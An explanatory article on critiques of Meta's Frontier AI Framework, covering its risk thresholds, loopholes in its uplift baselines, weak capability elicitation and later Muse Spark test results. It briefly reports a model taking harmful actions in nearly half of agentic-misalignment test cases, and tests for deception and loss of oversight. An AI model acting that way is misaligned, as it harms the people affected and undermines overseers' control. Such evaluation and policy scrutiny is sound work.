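# Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism of Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework

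## The Seoul commitments, Meta's framework and the post that criticised it

On 3 February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a safety policy that sets out which AI dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy covers frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of the day. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a one-person watchdog site called AI Lab Watch, criticised it the same day in a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. The post is a few hundred words long, and much of it is quotation. He thought Meta had given no details on how it would assess risk, had set a very high threshold for a cyber catastrophe, and could easily avoid ever having to stop work on a dangerous model.

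Meta's policy mattered more than most because Meta had long released models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter their learned parameters. A company that finds a danger in a model on its own servers can add a filter or switch the model off, but it cannot do either to copies that others have downloaded. Meta had no plans to stop releasing open weights. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, Meta wrote that open sourcing AI "is not optional" and called it essential to America's lead in technology.

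### What the companies promised in Seoul

Meta wrote the framework because it had promised to do so in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British and South Korean governments announced around the time of the summit, in May 2024, that sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments. The signatories included Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

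The text is mainly about thresholds, the points at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". (A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or filtering its use.) Each company undertook to set out its thresholds. It should also explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and check whether a model had crossed a threshold or was getting close. A note at the end says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't say who should be able to do so.

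The companies promised to write down the process they would follow if a model's risk reached the threshold, and to develop and deploy the model further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised some transparency about how they carried out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

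The commitments don't specify where the thresholds should sit. A company could set its own at a danger so remote that no model would reach it for years and still have thresholds, a process and a published document. Stein-Perlman noticed this straight away in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, which he posted on 21 May 2024. Part of him thought the promises were the best possible short of every company committing to one specific policy, but he wrote that the placement of the thresholds and the strength of the mitigations were "absolutely crucial" and hard to write commitments about. As far as he could tell, hardly anyone read the existing policies closely or checked whether companies followed them. He wrote that people might not notice if a company produced a basically meaningless RSP (his term for these documents, after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy). His post on Meta,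 a little under nine months later, was in effect an attempt to check one company's policy for this problem.

Meta published its promised framework on time. Many other companies missed the deadline, and some never published a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Six of the original sixteen are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

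### Meta's framework in outline

Many safety frameworks start from an ability, such as skill at hacking, and set out what a company should do once a model has it. Meta (2025) instead starts from the harm, an approach it calls "outcomes-led". Meta's reason is that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, while the disasters to be prevented stay much the same as the technology changes.

Under the framework, Meta first lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then works backwards. For each outcome, it writes one or more threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of how someone could use a model to cause that outcome. It then identifies the abilities a model would need for each scenario and tests for them. If a model has all of them and they are strong enough, Meta tests further to see whether the model could carry out the scenario.

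Meta reasons that if the model cannot get an attacker through an essential part of the path, the attacker is still stuck, however much the model helps elsewhere. But getting through one essential part does not show that the attacker would succeed, because other barriers may remain. Meta says it would then look for them.

An outcome qualifies only if it meets four criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to it, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate. The harm must be large and devastating. The outcome must be "net new", meaning nobody can cause it at that scale, with that level of skill or for that cost using existing tools. Its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Six outcomes in two domains qualified in 2025.

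In cybersecurity they are:

- the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a well-protected corporate network;
- the automated discovery and exploitation of critical "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that defenders have not yet found and patched;
- widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale.

In chemical and biological risks they are:

- the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill;
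- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people;
- the development by highly skilled people of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta then sorts each model into one of three risk levels. The lower two depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task beyond what their existing resources allow. The highest depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model.

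| Level and label | When a model belongs there | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: "Release" | It gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario. | Meta may release it, with mitigations and security that depend on the test results and the kind of release. |
| High: "Do not release" | It gives significant uplift but does not enable any threat scenario. | Only a core research team has access. Meta applies mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate. |
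| Critical: "Stop development" | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context. | Only a small number of experts have access. Meta pauses and looks for remaining barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds none, it develops the model no further until it has adequate mitigations. |

The labels "Do not release" and "Stop development" sound more absolute than the rules they describe. Meta can release a model once its risk falls to moderate, and can resume development once it has found adequate mitigations. The Seoul text allows this because its promises also apply to the risk that remains after mitigation. Meta makes these decisions itself, consulting outside experts where it thinks that appropriate, and an internal leadership team approves the release.

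### Two versions, or possibly three

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of Meta's framework dated 3 February 2025. The copy is titled "Version 1.1", but in it Meta calls the document "the first iteration". The change log that Meta later published lists an "Initial version" on that same date and nothing between it and 2026. If a version 1.0 with different wording existed, Meta has not recorded what it changed. The passages that Stein-Perlman quoted about network break-ins and zero-days match the archived copy word for word, so it seems safe to treat that copy as the text he was criticising.

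The second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced the 2025 text after fourteen months. Its change log gives the date 7 April 2026, and Meta announced it a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard for the upper two levels, which appears to cover more models. It added a third domain, loss of control, for when people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It promised to publish a report on risks and test results with each frontier release, and it named the executives responsible. It also changed the consequences from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

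Whether the new version is a stronger policy depends on which change is considered. Meta called it "more rigorous", but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, judged that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta was still using the second version that month, when it classified a new model by that version's risk levels in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

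### AI Lab Watch and the post

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. The site listed steps AI companies could take to make their work safer and scored the companies on whether they took them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) he described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people, and is just me". He later redid the scorecard from scratch, but admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and his EA Forum profile now lists it under "Previously".

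The site also had a page collecting the companies' commitments. When he announced it in May 2024, he urged companies to explain publicly what they planned to do in various situations, but to keep those explanations separate from binding commitments. That distinction is useful when reading Meta's framework, where "we will" and "we would typically" appear close together.

Before Meta published its framework, Stein-Perlman had called all existing RSPs "super weak" in notes on what the companies were doing, and had advised readers not to expect them to matter. He was therefore unlikely to be impressed by another one, which is a reason to read his criticism with some caution. But he had read many of these documents, and most of his claims about Meta's are specific enough to check against the text.

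Stein-Perlman opens the post by predicting several more such policies within the week, as companies "try to look like they're meeting the Seoul summit commitments" before the Paris deadline. He notes that Meta gives no details on risk assessment, quotes the six outcomes, and says the threshold for the cyber ones "seems very high to me". He calls the commitment "very high-level", on a par with OpenAI's equivalent policy, and finds the mitigations unpromising where Meta gives any detail. Meta's examples were fine-tuning (further training), filtering for misuse, blocking users by sanctions list or location, and releasing in stages. He thinks Meta is mostly promising not to release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and to have safeguards that hold up decently against "jailbreaks" (users' attempts to get round them) if it offers such a model over the internet from its own servers.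 He adds that Meta could easily avoid ever triggering "Stop development", by narrowing the deployment it proposes or by pointing to mitigations so heavy that they would make the model much less useful. In a footnote he describes "one of several loopholes", which is that Meta measures uplift against a baseline that includes existing AI models, so it could release a dangerous model if a similarly dangerous one was already out.

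That is nearly all of it. He gives a sentence or two to each point and does not argue any of them at length.

### How people received it

The EA Forum copy of the post received no comments and the LessWrong copy received two, both friendlier to Meta than the post was. Aidan O'Gara was "very happy" to see the framework and found it a meaningfully stronger commitment against deploying dangerous capabilities than he had expected, although he doubted that the line between High and Critical made sense. Campbell Hutcheson was glad to see more of these documents because he thought they would become the basis for an industry audit standard and then for a law. He thought they would converge more easily if they were more alike.

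O'Gara and Hutcheson welcomed the framework for different reasons. O'Gara was judging what Meta had written, against low expectations. Hutcheson's point would apply to a weak framework as well as a strong one, and if he was right, weak wording would matter more, because lawmakers might copy it. He was at least right about the general trend. By December 2025, METR was citing guidance from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the companies' own policies.

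The framework received a little commentary elsewhere. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for keeping its promise but objected that the framework covered only people's misuse of models and that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. Stein-Perlman makes neither objection in his post, though his footnote comes close to the second.

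When Google DeepMind updated its own framework just after the Meta post, Stein-Perlman wrote that he would probably cover the upcoming policies together in one post at the end. Instead, in the week of the Paris summit, he published a short note, which is on the LessWrong page titled *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*. By his count, half of the companies that had promised a policy had delivered one, including Meta. He called the policies "all vague and weak" and responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in general "mostly toothless".

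A commenter, Dan H, objected that this grouped dissimilar policies together. He wrote that the thresholds in xAI's draft were concrete and not extremely high, and that Meta's policy was "very different from DeepMind's or xAI's". Stein-Perlman conceded most of the point about xAI and apologised for being sloppy. He did not concede anything about Meta, and he had little apparent reason to. Dan H did not explain how Meta's policy differed, and since he was defending xAI's, he may well have meant that Meta's was worse.

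Stein-Perlman published little about Meta after that. Of the posts on his EA Forum page, five have DeepMind in the title and one has Meta. In July 2025, while criticising xAI for releasing a leading model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, he said he wrote very little criticism of xAI "(and Meta)" because there was much less to write about than with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said there was less to write about xAI because it did so little on safety, which made it worse than the others, but he did not explicitly say the same of Meta.

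## Whether the danger thresholds are too high or too vague

Stein-Perlman called the threshold for the cyber outcomes very high without giving a reason, and he did not say the same of the chemical and biological outcomes. Meta's threat scenarios for each outcome may explain why he singled out cyber.

### What a model would have to do

Meta's 2025 framework gives one or two scenarios for each of the six outcomes. The cyber scenarios also include a price or speed that the model has to beat.

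| Outcome | Threat scenario | Price or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a well-protected company | The model carries out the whole attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security, for example to demand a ransom or steal the company's critical intellectual property. | Significantly below black-market cost "and/or" in a short time |
| Zero-day vulnerabilities | The model finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-defended software that would take expert teams a month or more, on average, to find. | Significantly below black-market cost "and/or" in a short time |
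| Fraud and scams | The model runs a scam from start to finish, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money. | Significantly below black-market cost |
| Spread of known medium-impact weapons | Small cells of low or moderate skill become able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work, or to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. | None |
| Spread of high-impact biological weapons | A well-resourced, highly skilled group can obtain a high-impact agent and scale up production, or can improve a medium-impact agent to match one. | None |
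| New high-impact biological weapons | A group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new agent. | None |

All three cyber scenarios require the model to do the whole job, whereas in the chemical and biological scenarios it helps people do the work. Two of the cyber scenarios also require the model to beat a good defence. These requirements leave out a lot of serious harm. For example, none of the three cyber scenarios covers a gang that uses a model to ransom a hundred poorly protected hospitals through known software flaws, or a gang whose model does nine-tenths of a break-in at a well-defended bank and leaves the rest to a person.

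The "and/or" lowers the bar a little, because it makes speed alone enough in two of the scenarios. A model that took an afternoon to find flaws that normally take a month to find would qualify, even if using it cost more than hiring a black-market hacker. Meta doesn't say how short a "short amount of time" is, or how much cheaper "significantly less" is.

Stein-Perlman may not have seen these exact cyber scenarios. They come from the archived version 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to 14 July 2025 rather than February. In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body that includes Meta, quoted the scenarios for low-skill actors in the same words as version 1.1. Meta could still have reworded the cyber scenarios before July.

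Meta started from outcomes partly because it thought they would last longer than any list of capabilities. It also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because the model has a particular ability, which could hold back useful models, and to concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of spreading its effort across theoretical ones. The Frontier Model Forum fairly noted that outcome thresholds connect a model directly to real harms, but that realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to define and test. A capability threshold can simply be a test score, while an outcome threshold requires someone to judge whether a model with that score would lead to a disaster. Much of the vagueness in Meta's framework comes from the need for this judgment.

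### How Meta defines its terms

Meta classifies a model as High if it provides "significant uplift", meaning it "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" needed for a catastrophe. To measure uplift, Meta may run a study comparing people who have the model with a control group that has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models".

The test for Critical is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an outcome, and Meta adds that the model must be "an essential controlling factor" in that outcome. The "net new" test applies to outcomes, not models.

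The definition of significant uplift is close to circular, and Meta offers no numerical measure instead. It admits in a footnote that the science of evaluation can't yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", so experts make a judgement and "senior-level decision-makers" approve it. Meta says much the same about the earlier step of deciding whether a model's relevant abilities are strong enough to need closer testing. It also withholds the full details of its scenarios and lists of abilities because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. An outsider who knew a model's test scores still couldn't work out its risk level.

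Other companies' thresholds were vague too. The Frontier Model Forum found that every biosafety threshold it examined relied on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which left developers to use their own judgement. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, but judged that Meta had set its trigger for mitigation too high and had left it unclear who makes the decisions. This criticism supports Stein-Perlman's complaint and applies beyond cyber.

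### Counting rival models in the baseline

The loophole in Stein-Perlman's footnote arises because the control group's resources include "existing AI models". Suppose a novice can complete 10% of a dangerous task with the internet alone, 50% with a rival company's model and 52% with Meta's. Meta's model improves on the internet alone by 42 percentage points, but on the rival's model by only two. Meta could call the two-point improvement insignificant and release its model.

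The test for Critical has the same weakness. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Under Meta's definition it probably would not, because the scenario could occur without "this particular model". Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also read the test as a comparison with what is already available, but found it unclear how Meta applies it in practice.

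A good argument for such a comparison is that a company's decision to release a model should depend on the marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to the existing danger. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding Meta's may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, and easier to measure than total risk, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

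One of their objections is that the reasoning depends on assumptions that may be false. An attacker may not know that the rival's model is dangerous, may find it harder to use, or may get more help from using both models than from either alone. The company also has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, and it has an incentive to judge them weak.

The other objection is that each release moves the baseline. If four companies in turn release models that each improve an attacker's chances by five percentage points, each company can say its model added little, but together they have improved the attacker's chances by twenty points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a quicker version in which the least careful company sets the standard and the others lower theirs to match.

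Some companies use a fixed baseline to avoid this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI compared its own with the tools available in 2021. The Forum warned that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes, and it left the choice of baseline open. But a fixed year would have closed the loophole Stein-Perlman identified. OpenAI lets itself relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it promises to say so publicly and to stay more protective than the rival, conditions that Meta's framework lacks.

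Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta could release a model if an existing one was similarly dangerous "given how it's deployed". That qualification matters for a company that publishes weights, because a rival's model that runs behind filters on the rival's own servers is less dangerous than the same model with open weights. A fair comparison would take this into account. Meta says that its tests consider how it plans to release a model, but it doesn't say whether the control group gets the rival's model with its safeguards on or off.

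### Whether High and Critical are different levels

Aidan O'Gara's doubt about the line between High and Critical came from an argument that would make the framework stricter than Meta intended. It goes like this:

1. Meta counts an outcome as net new if nobody can currently cause it at a given scale, with a given kind of attacker or for a given cost.
2. Some threat scenarios are already possible for someone who is willing to spend enough. The anthrax attacks showed that people can make biological weapons.
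3. Any uplift towards such a scenario saves time or money, so there is some budget at which an attacker could not have managed it before and now can.
4. At that budget, the model uniquely enables the scenario.
5. A model that gives uplift towards such a scenario is therefore always Critical and never High.

He asked whether he had missed something. The fourth step seems to be the weak point, because O'Gara lets the budget be whatever makes the argument work, while Meta's cyber scenarios fix the budget in advance. If a black-market break-in costs $100,000 and a model reduces the price to $95,000, the attack is not "significantly" cheaper, so the model has not enabled the scenario. High can then mean that a model brings attackers closer to carrying out the scenario, and Critical that it enables them to do so.

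This preserves the distinction but doesn't define the boundary. It also fails for the last biological scenario, in which a well-resourced group can "meaningfully accelerate" its work on a new agent. Significant uplift is nearly the same as carrying out that scenario, so O'Gara's conclusion appears to be right in this case.

Meta's wording also leaves a gap between High and Critical. A model counts as High only if it doesn't enable any scenario, and as Critical only if it uniquely enables one. Suppose a rival's model already enables a scenario and Meta's new model enables it far more cheaply. The new model gives significant uplift, so it isn't Moderate. It enables a scenario, so it isn't High. It isn't Critical either, because the rival's model also enables the scenario.

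The Center for AI Policy instead criticized Meta's first tests for checking whether a model has "all" of the abilities that a scenario requires, since a model that helps with only one important step could escape closer attention. Meta reasons that an attack fails if an essential ability is missing, but the attacker may have the ability that the model lacks. For example, a competent hacker who can already move around inside a network may need help only with getting in. The objection is strongest against the test for Critical, because a model can in principle reach High by improving performance on key tasks without having every ability on the list.

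### A model that does two weeks of expert work

Imagine that Meta trains a model that finds and exploits flaws in a popular web browser. The flaws would take a team of experts two weeks to find, and the model finds them overnight for a few hundred dollars.

The model isn't Critical, because the scenario requires flaws that take a month or more to find. It is probably High, since it does work that skilled people charge a lot for. But if a rival's model already finds similar flaws, the measured uplift is small and Meta's model could be Moderate. It could also be Moderate if Meta's senior staff decided that finding flaws that take two weeks doesn't provide significant uplift towards finding ones that take a month. The same test results could lead to "Release" or "Do not release", and Meta's executives would choose between them.

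Even the one-month figure is imprecise, because Meta doesn't say how large the expert team is. Ten people can do more work in two weeks than two people can in a month.

The xAI draft policy that Dan H defended gave example benchmarks and scores for misuse, while Meta had published no such scores. In his reply, Stein-Perlman agreed that xAI's scores seemed reasonably low, but he said a low threshold doesn't help much if a company only runs a benchmark on a model trained to refuse and counts its refusals as success.

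### The 2026 thresholds

In version 2 of the framework, Meta rewrote all three cyber outcomes but barely changed the chemical and biological ones. Its claim that outcomes last longer than capabilities has so far held up only for chemical and biological risks.

Most of the cyber changes lower the thresholds. For a break-in, the target now needs only security "typical for that class of environment", and the model only has to contribute substantially to the attack, not carry out all of it. The hospitals in the earlier example would now count if the losses were large enough. The fraud outcome now includes extortion, and a model can qualify by automating some parts of a scam. But Meta also raised the thresholds by requiring all three cyber outcomes to involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and it kept the month of expert work for zero-days.

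Meta also changed the risk levels. A model is now High if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to a scenario, and Critical if continuing to develop it could do so. Meta defines substantially contributing as being "a material factor". Meta keeps "uniquely enable" only as a second way for a model to be Critical, for risks that it cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. This removes most of O'Gara's problem, because High and Critical now differ mainly in when the danger arises, though what counts as "material" is still a matter of judgement.

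Meta partly closed the loophole for rival models. An outcome is now net new if nobody can cause it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", and the cyber scenarios compare cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group has existing AI models, so it could still measure low uplift.

Meta also introduced some numbers for cyber. Its first tests are simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Meta rates the model Moderate or lower if it scores below 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to harder tests. High results include completing a realistic attack on a corporate network within ten attempts without setting off any alarms, and producing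 a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. The harder tests can also include automating any single step that currently holds attackers back, which partly answers the Center for AI Policy. Meta gives no comparable number for fraud.

In the new third domain, loss of control, Meta looks at whether people could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it afterwards. Meta gives a model harder tests if, for example, the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

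The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the level, which resolves much of the earlier complaint about who decides. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that the updated frameworks of five companies, including Meta, "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and clear decision authority. Its summary did not specify which of these problems applied to Meta.

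The hypothetical model with the two-week browser flaws would probably be rated High under these rules. It would likely pass 75% on the simple challenges, and Meta lists a working exploit for a critical browser flaw as an example of a High result, whether or not a rival's model could produce one too. But the scenario behind that test still describes flaws that take experts a month or more to find, while the test itself doesn't mention time, so Meta would have to decide which to follow.

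## What the framework says about testing, and how Meta tested its models

Stein-Perlman's first complaint was that Meta gave "No details on risk assessment". Taken literally, this is too strong, because Meta describes a process with several steps. But Meta says much more about the order of the steps than about what its staff would do at each step.

### The process in the 2025 framework

Meta starts by writing down what it expects of a planned model, including its abilities, its uses and the computing power it will need. It then picks comparable models from Meta and other companies as a "reference class". During development, it compares the new model with this class to see whether the model is turning out as expected and to decide which tests to run.

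Meta first runs an "absence validation test" on an early saved version of the model, to check whether it lacks the abilities that a threat scenario requires. For a break-in at a well-protected company, Meta's example is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. For most of the biological scenarios, it is PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality. If the model lacks these abilities, Meta continues to train and monitor it. Deeper tests for other models may include uplift studies and red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help out of the model. The leadership team that approves releases can also ask for more testing or mitigations.

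Meta also says briefly that when it tests a model, it would try to account for the tools and supporting software an attacker might add, and for the possibility that the model behaves deceptively during the test.

The framework omits the details an outsider would need to check any of this. Meta says it does "not have a fixed set of evaluations", and the only test it names is CyberSecEval, its own set of cybersecurity tests. It gives no pass marks. It "typically" repeats its tests as a model nears or completes training, whereas by 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Meta plans to keep sharing "relevant information" about its evaluations but doesn't promise to publish the results.

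Meta says it didn't commit to specific tests because the science is young and new tests keep appearing. That's fair, since a list from February 2025 would have become outdated, but Meta could have published the tests it was using at the time and revised the list later. Meta could follow every step in the framework by giving a model a short multiple-choice quiz, or by paying professional hackers to work with it for a month. Stein-Perlman was right that readers can't tell from the framework which of these to expect.

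### Why the details mattered

CyberSecEval, the only test the framework names, was an awkward choice. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta had cited models' low scores on CyberSecEval 2 to argue that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. But Meta had not let the models reason step by step before answering, or use tools. When other researchers reran the tests and allowed both, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

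Stein-Perlman objected to Meta's reasoning, because a test on which a model scores 5% when it could score 100% can't rule out much. He did not think the model was dangerous. In CyberSecEval 3, Meta listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but, he wrote, kept the same method.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It matters especially for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can add tools or train it further, perhaps with methods that didn't exist when the company ran its tests. The company therefore has to estimate what the model will be able to do after other people have worked on it, as well as what it can do at release.

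In September 2024, Stein-Perlman ranked companies on how they tested for dangerous capabilities. He put DeepMind first, followed by OpenAI and Anthropic close together, then Meta far behind them, and everyone else well behind Meta. He wrote that Meta tested for a limited range of dangers, didn't report some of its methods and results, and had very poor elicitation. He endorsed the ranking only weakly, and it didn't account for the quality of individual tests, which he thought might matter more.

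Other companies' elicitation was also poor. Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one group of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. Unlike Meta, these companies had published enough for Stein-Perlman to find the problem.

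According to Stein-Perlman in June 2025, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but did not share the results. This seems to be the best evidence for his complaint. The framework let Meta choose its own tests and keep the results private, and Meta did so with Llama 4, its next major models after the framework.

A year later, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* included some biological results for one of those models, Llama 4 Maverick, as a comparison. Maverick scored 26% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, about half the score of Meta's new model. It scored 86% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge; one group of experts had scored about 60% on a subset of the questions. These scores don't show that Llama 4 was dangerous, since the second test is too easy to separate recent models, but results like these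 needed an explanation when Meta released the model.

Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, reflected this record. On 13 July 2025, it gave Meta 5% overall, against 27% for Anthropic, 21% for DeepMind and 17% for OpenAI. Meta got 1% for risk assessment, the category with the most weight, and zero for sharing information about risks. About four of its five points came from research that helped other people work on safety. Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment is probably too far above Meta's 1% for the choice of weights to explain the gap, but Meta's two-point lead over xAI in the overall scores means very little.

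### What Meta promised in 2026

In version 2 of the framework, Meta still has no fixed set of tests and still "typically" repeats them. But it makes much more specific promises about elicitation. It says that:

- it will give models suitable tools and a generous allowance of text to work with;
- it will read records of the tests to look for failures that would be easy to fix;
- it may test a version trained to be helpful without refusing;
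- if it is considering releasing the weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do.

Meta also keeps some of its tests from the teams that train the models, so those teams can't train towards the answers. Its published reports are supposed to describe how Meta elicited the models' capabilities, the time and resources spent, and what access outside testers had. If Meta had followed these rules for CyberSecEval 2, it would have had to let the models use tools and publish enough detail for others to check the results.

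Version 2 also sets pass marks beyond the 75% score on simple hacking challenges. For example, Meta would accept a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of requests in a biosecurity test, scores at least 40% on MASK (a test of honesty under pressure), and takes harmful actions in at most 50% of cases in a test called Agentic Misalignment. The last two marks apply only to models that reach certain levels of ability.

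These marks aren't demanding. Meta released Muse Spark the day after the date on version 2. The model scored 89% on MASK, and the full Meta AI system refused 98% of the biosecurity requests. On Agentic Misalignment, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, just under the 50% limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta may well have known roughly how its model would score when it chose that limit. The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, took harmful actions only 1.1% of the time, so Meta could have met a much stricter limit within months.

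### How Meta tested Muse Spark

Meta published reports on three versions of Muse Spark between April and July 2026. All three ran on Meta's own servers, so Meta did not have to test what people could do with the weights. Meta has since released a more capable series, which it announced on 12 October in *Muse Wonder* (2026).

The second version, Contemplating, runs several copies of the model at once on hard problems. The third, 1.1, is also available to outside developers, who can connect it to their own tools. The cyber scores below are for a single attempt at each task.

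| | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 65.4% | No new test | 92.9% |
| Triggering known flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5% | No new test | 59.0% |
| Complete attacks across several machines (CyScenarioBench) | 0% | No new test | 0.5% |
| Chemical and biological risk before mitigations | High | High | High |
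| Cyber risk before mitigations | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta judged that its mitigations brought the remaining risk of all three down to moderate or lower.

#### Chemical and biological tests

Meta's most informative biological and chemical tests were 44 tasks that it developed with Faculty, an AI company, covering steps that usually hold attackers back. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points and "likely enabling" if it earned 70%. Muse Spark's answers were at least "possibly enabling" on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks, and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. A separate group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower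 the barriers for attackers.

This is much closer to the detail Stein-Perlman wanted. Meta also admitted that experts disagreed about the tasks, how to mark them, and the score at which a model would make a difference in the real world. Meta gave the model no tools in these tests, so it described the scores as a lower bound. It postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help highly skilled people develop new biological weapons, saying that the other outcomes were more relevant to a chat product.

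An open-weight model that Meta didn't name did about as well, reaching the lower mark on 8 of the chemical tasks, 9 of the biological ones and 12 of the others. Meta still rated Muse Spark High, although it could have used the loophole in Stein-Perlman's footnote and argued that Muse Spark added little to what attackers already had.

#### Cyber tests

The first Muse Spark solved 79% of Cybench with ten attempts at each challenge, a score high enough to require harder tests under version 2. Irregular, an outside security company, ran those tests with its own software. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 tasks that each covered one part of an attack, but none of the ten complete attacks, even with 20 tries at each. It could usually look around a network and sometimes get in, but it couldn't move from one machine to the next.

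Meta rated the cyber risk moderate because the model could not combine the steps of an attack. This is reasonable if the attacker is relying on the model for everything. But Meta also wrote that reliable performance on single steps might meaningfully help attackers who could manage the rest, and it didn't say how much weight it gave this in the rating.

Meta was more cautious with Muse Spark 1.1, which solved 97% of Cybench in ten attempts. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, it solved only 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta still treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out.

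There is good evidence that Meta's elicitation had improved since CyberSecEval 2. Muse Spark could use a command line and write and run its own programs, with up to 24 hours for each attempt. Meta found no significant difference between its own results and Irregular's on Irregular's challenges. It also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym with the software it used for Muse Spark, and Claude scored 72.2%, higher than the 66.6% Anthropic had published. Claude should have scored lower if Meta's setup had severely limited models' performance.

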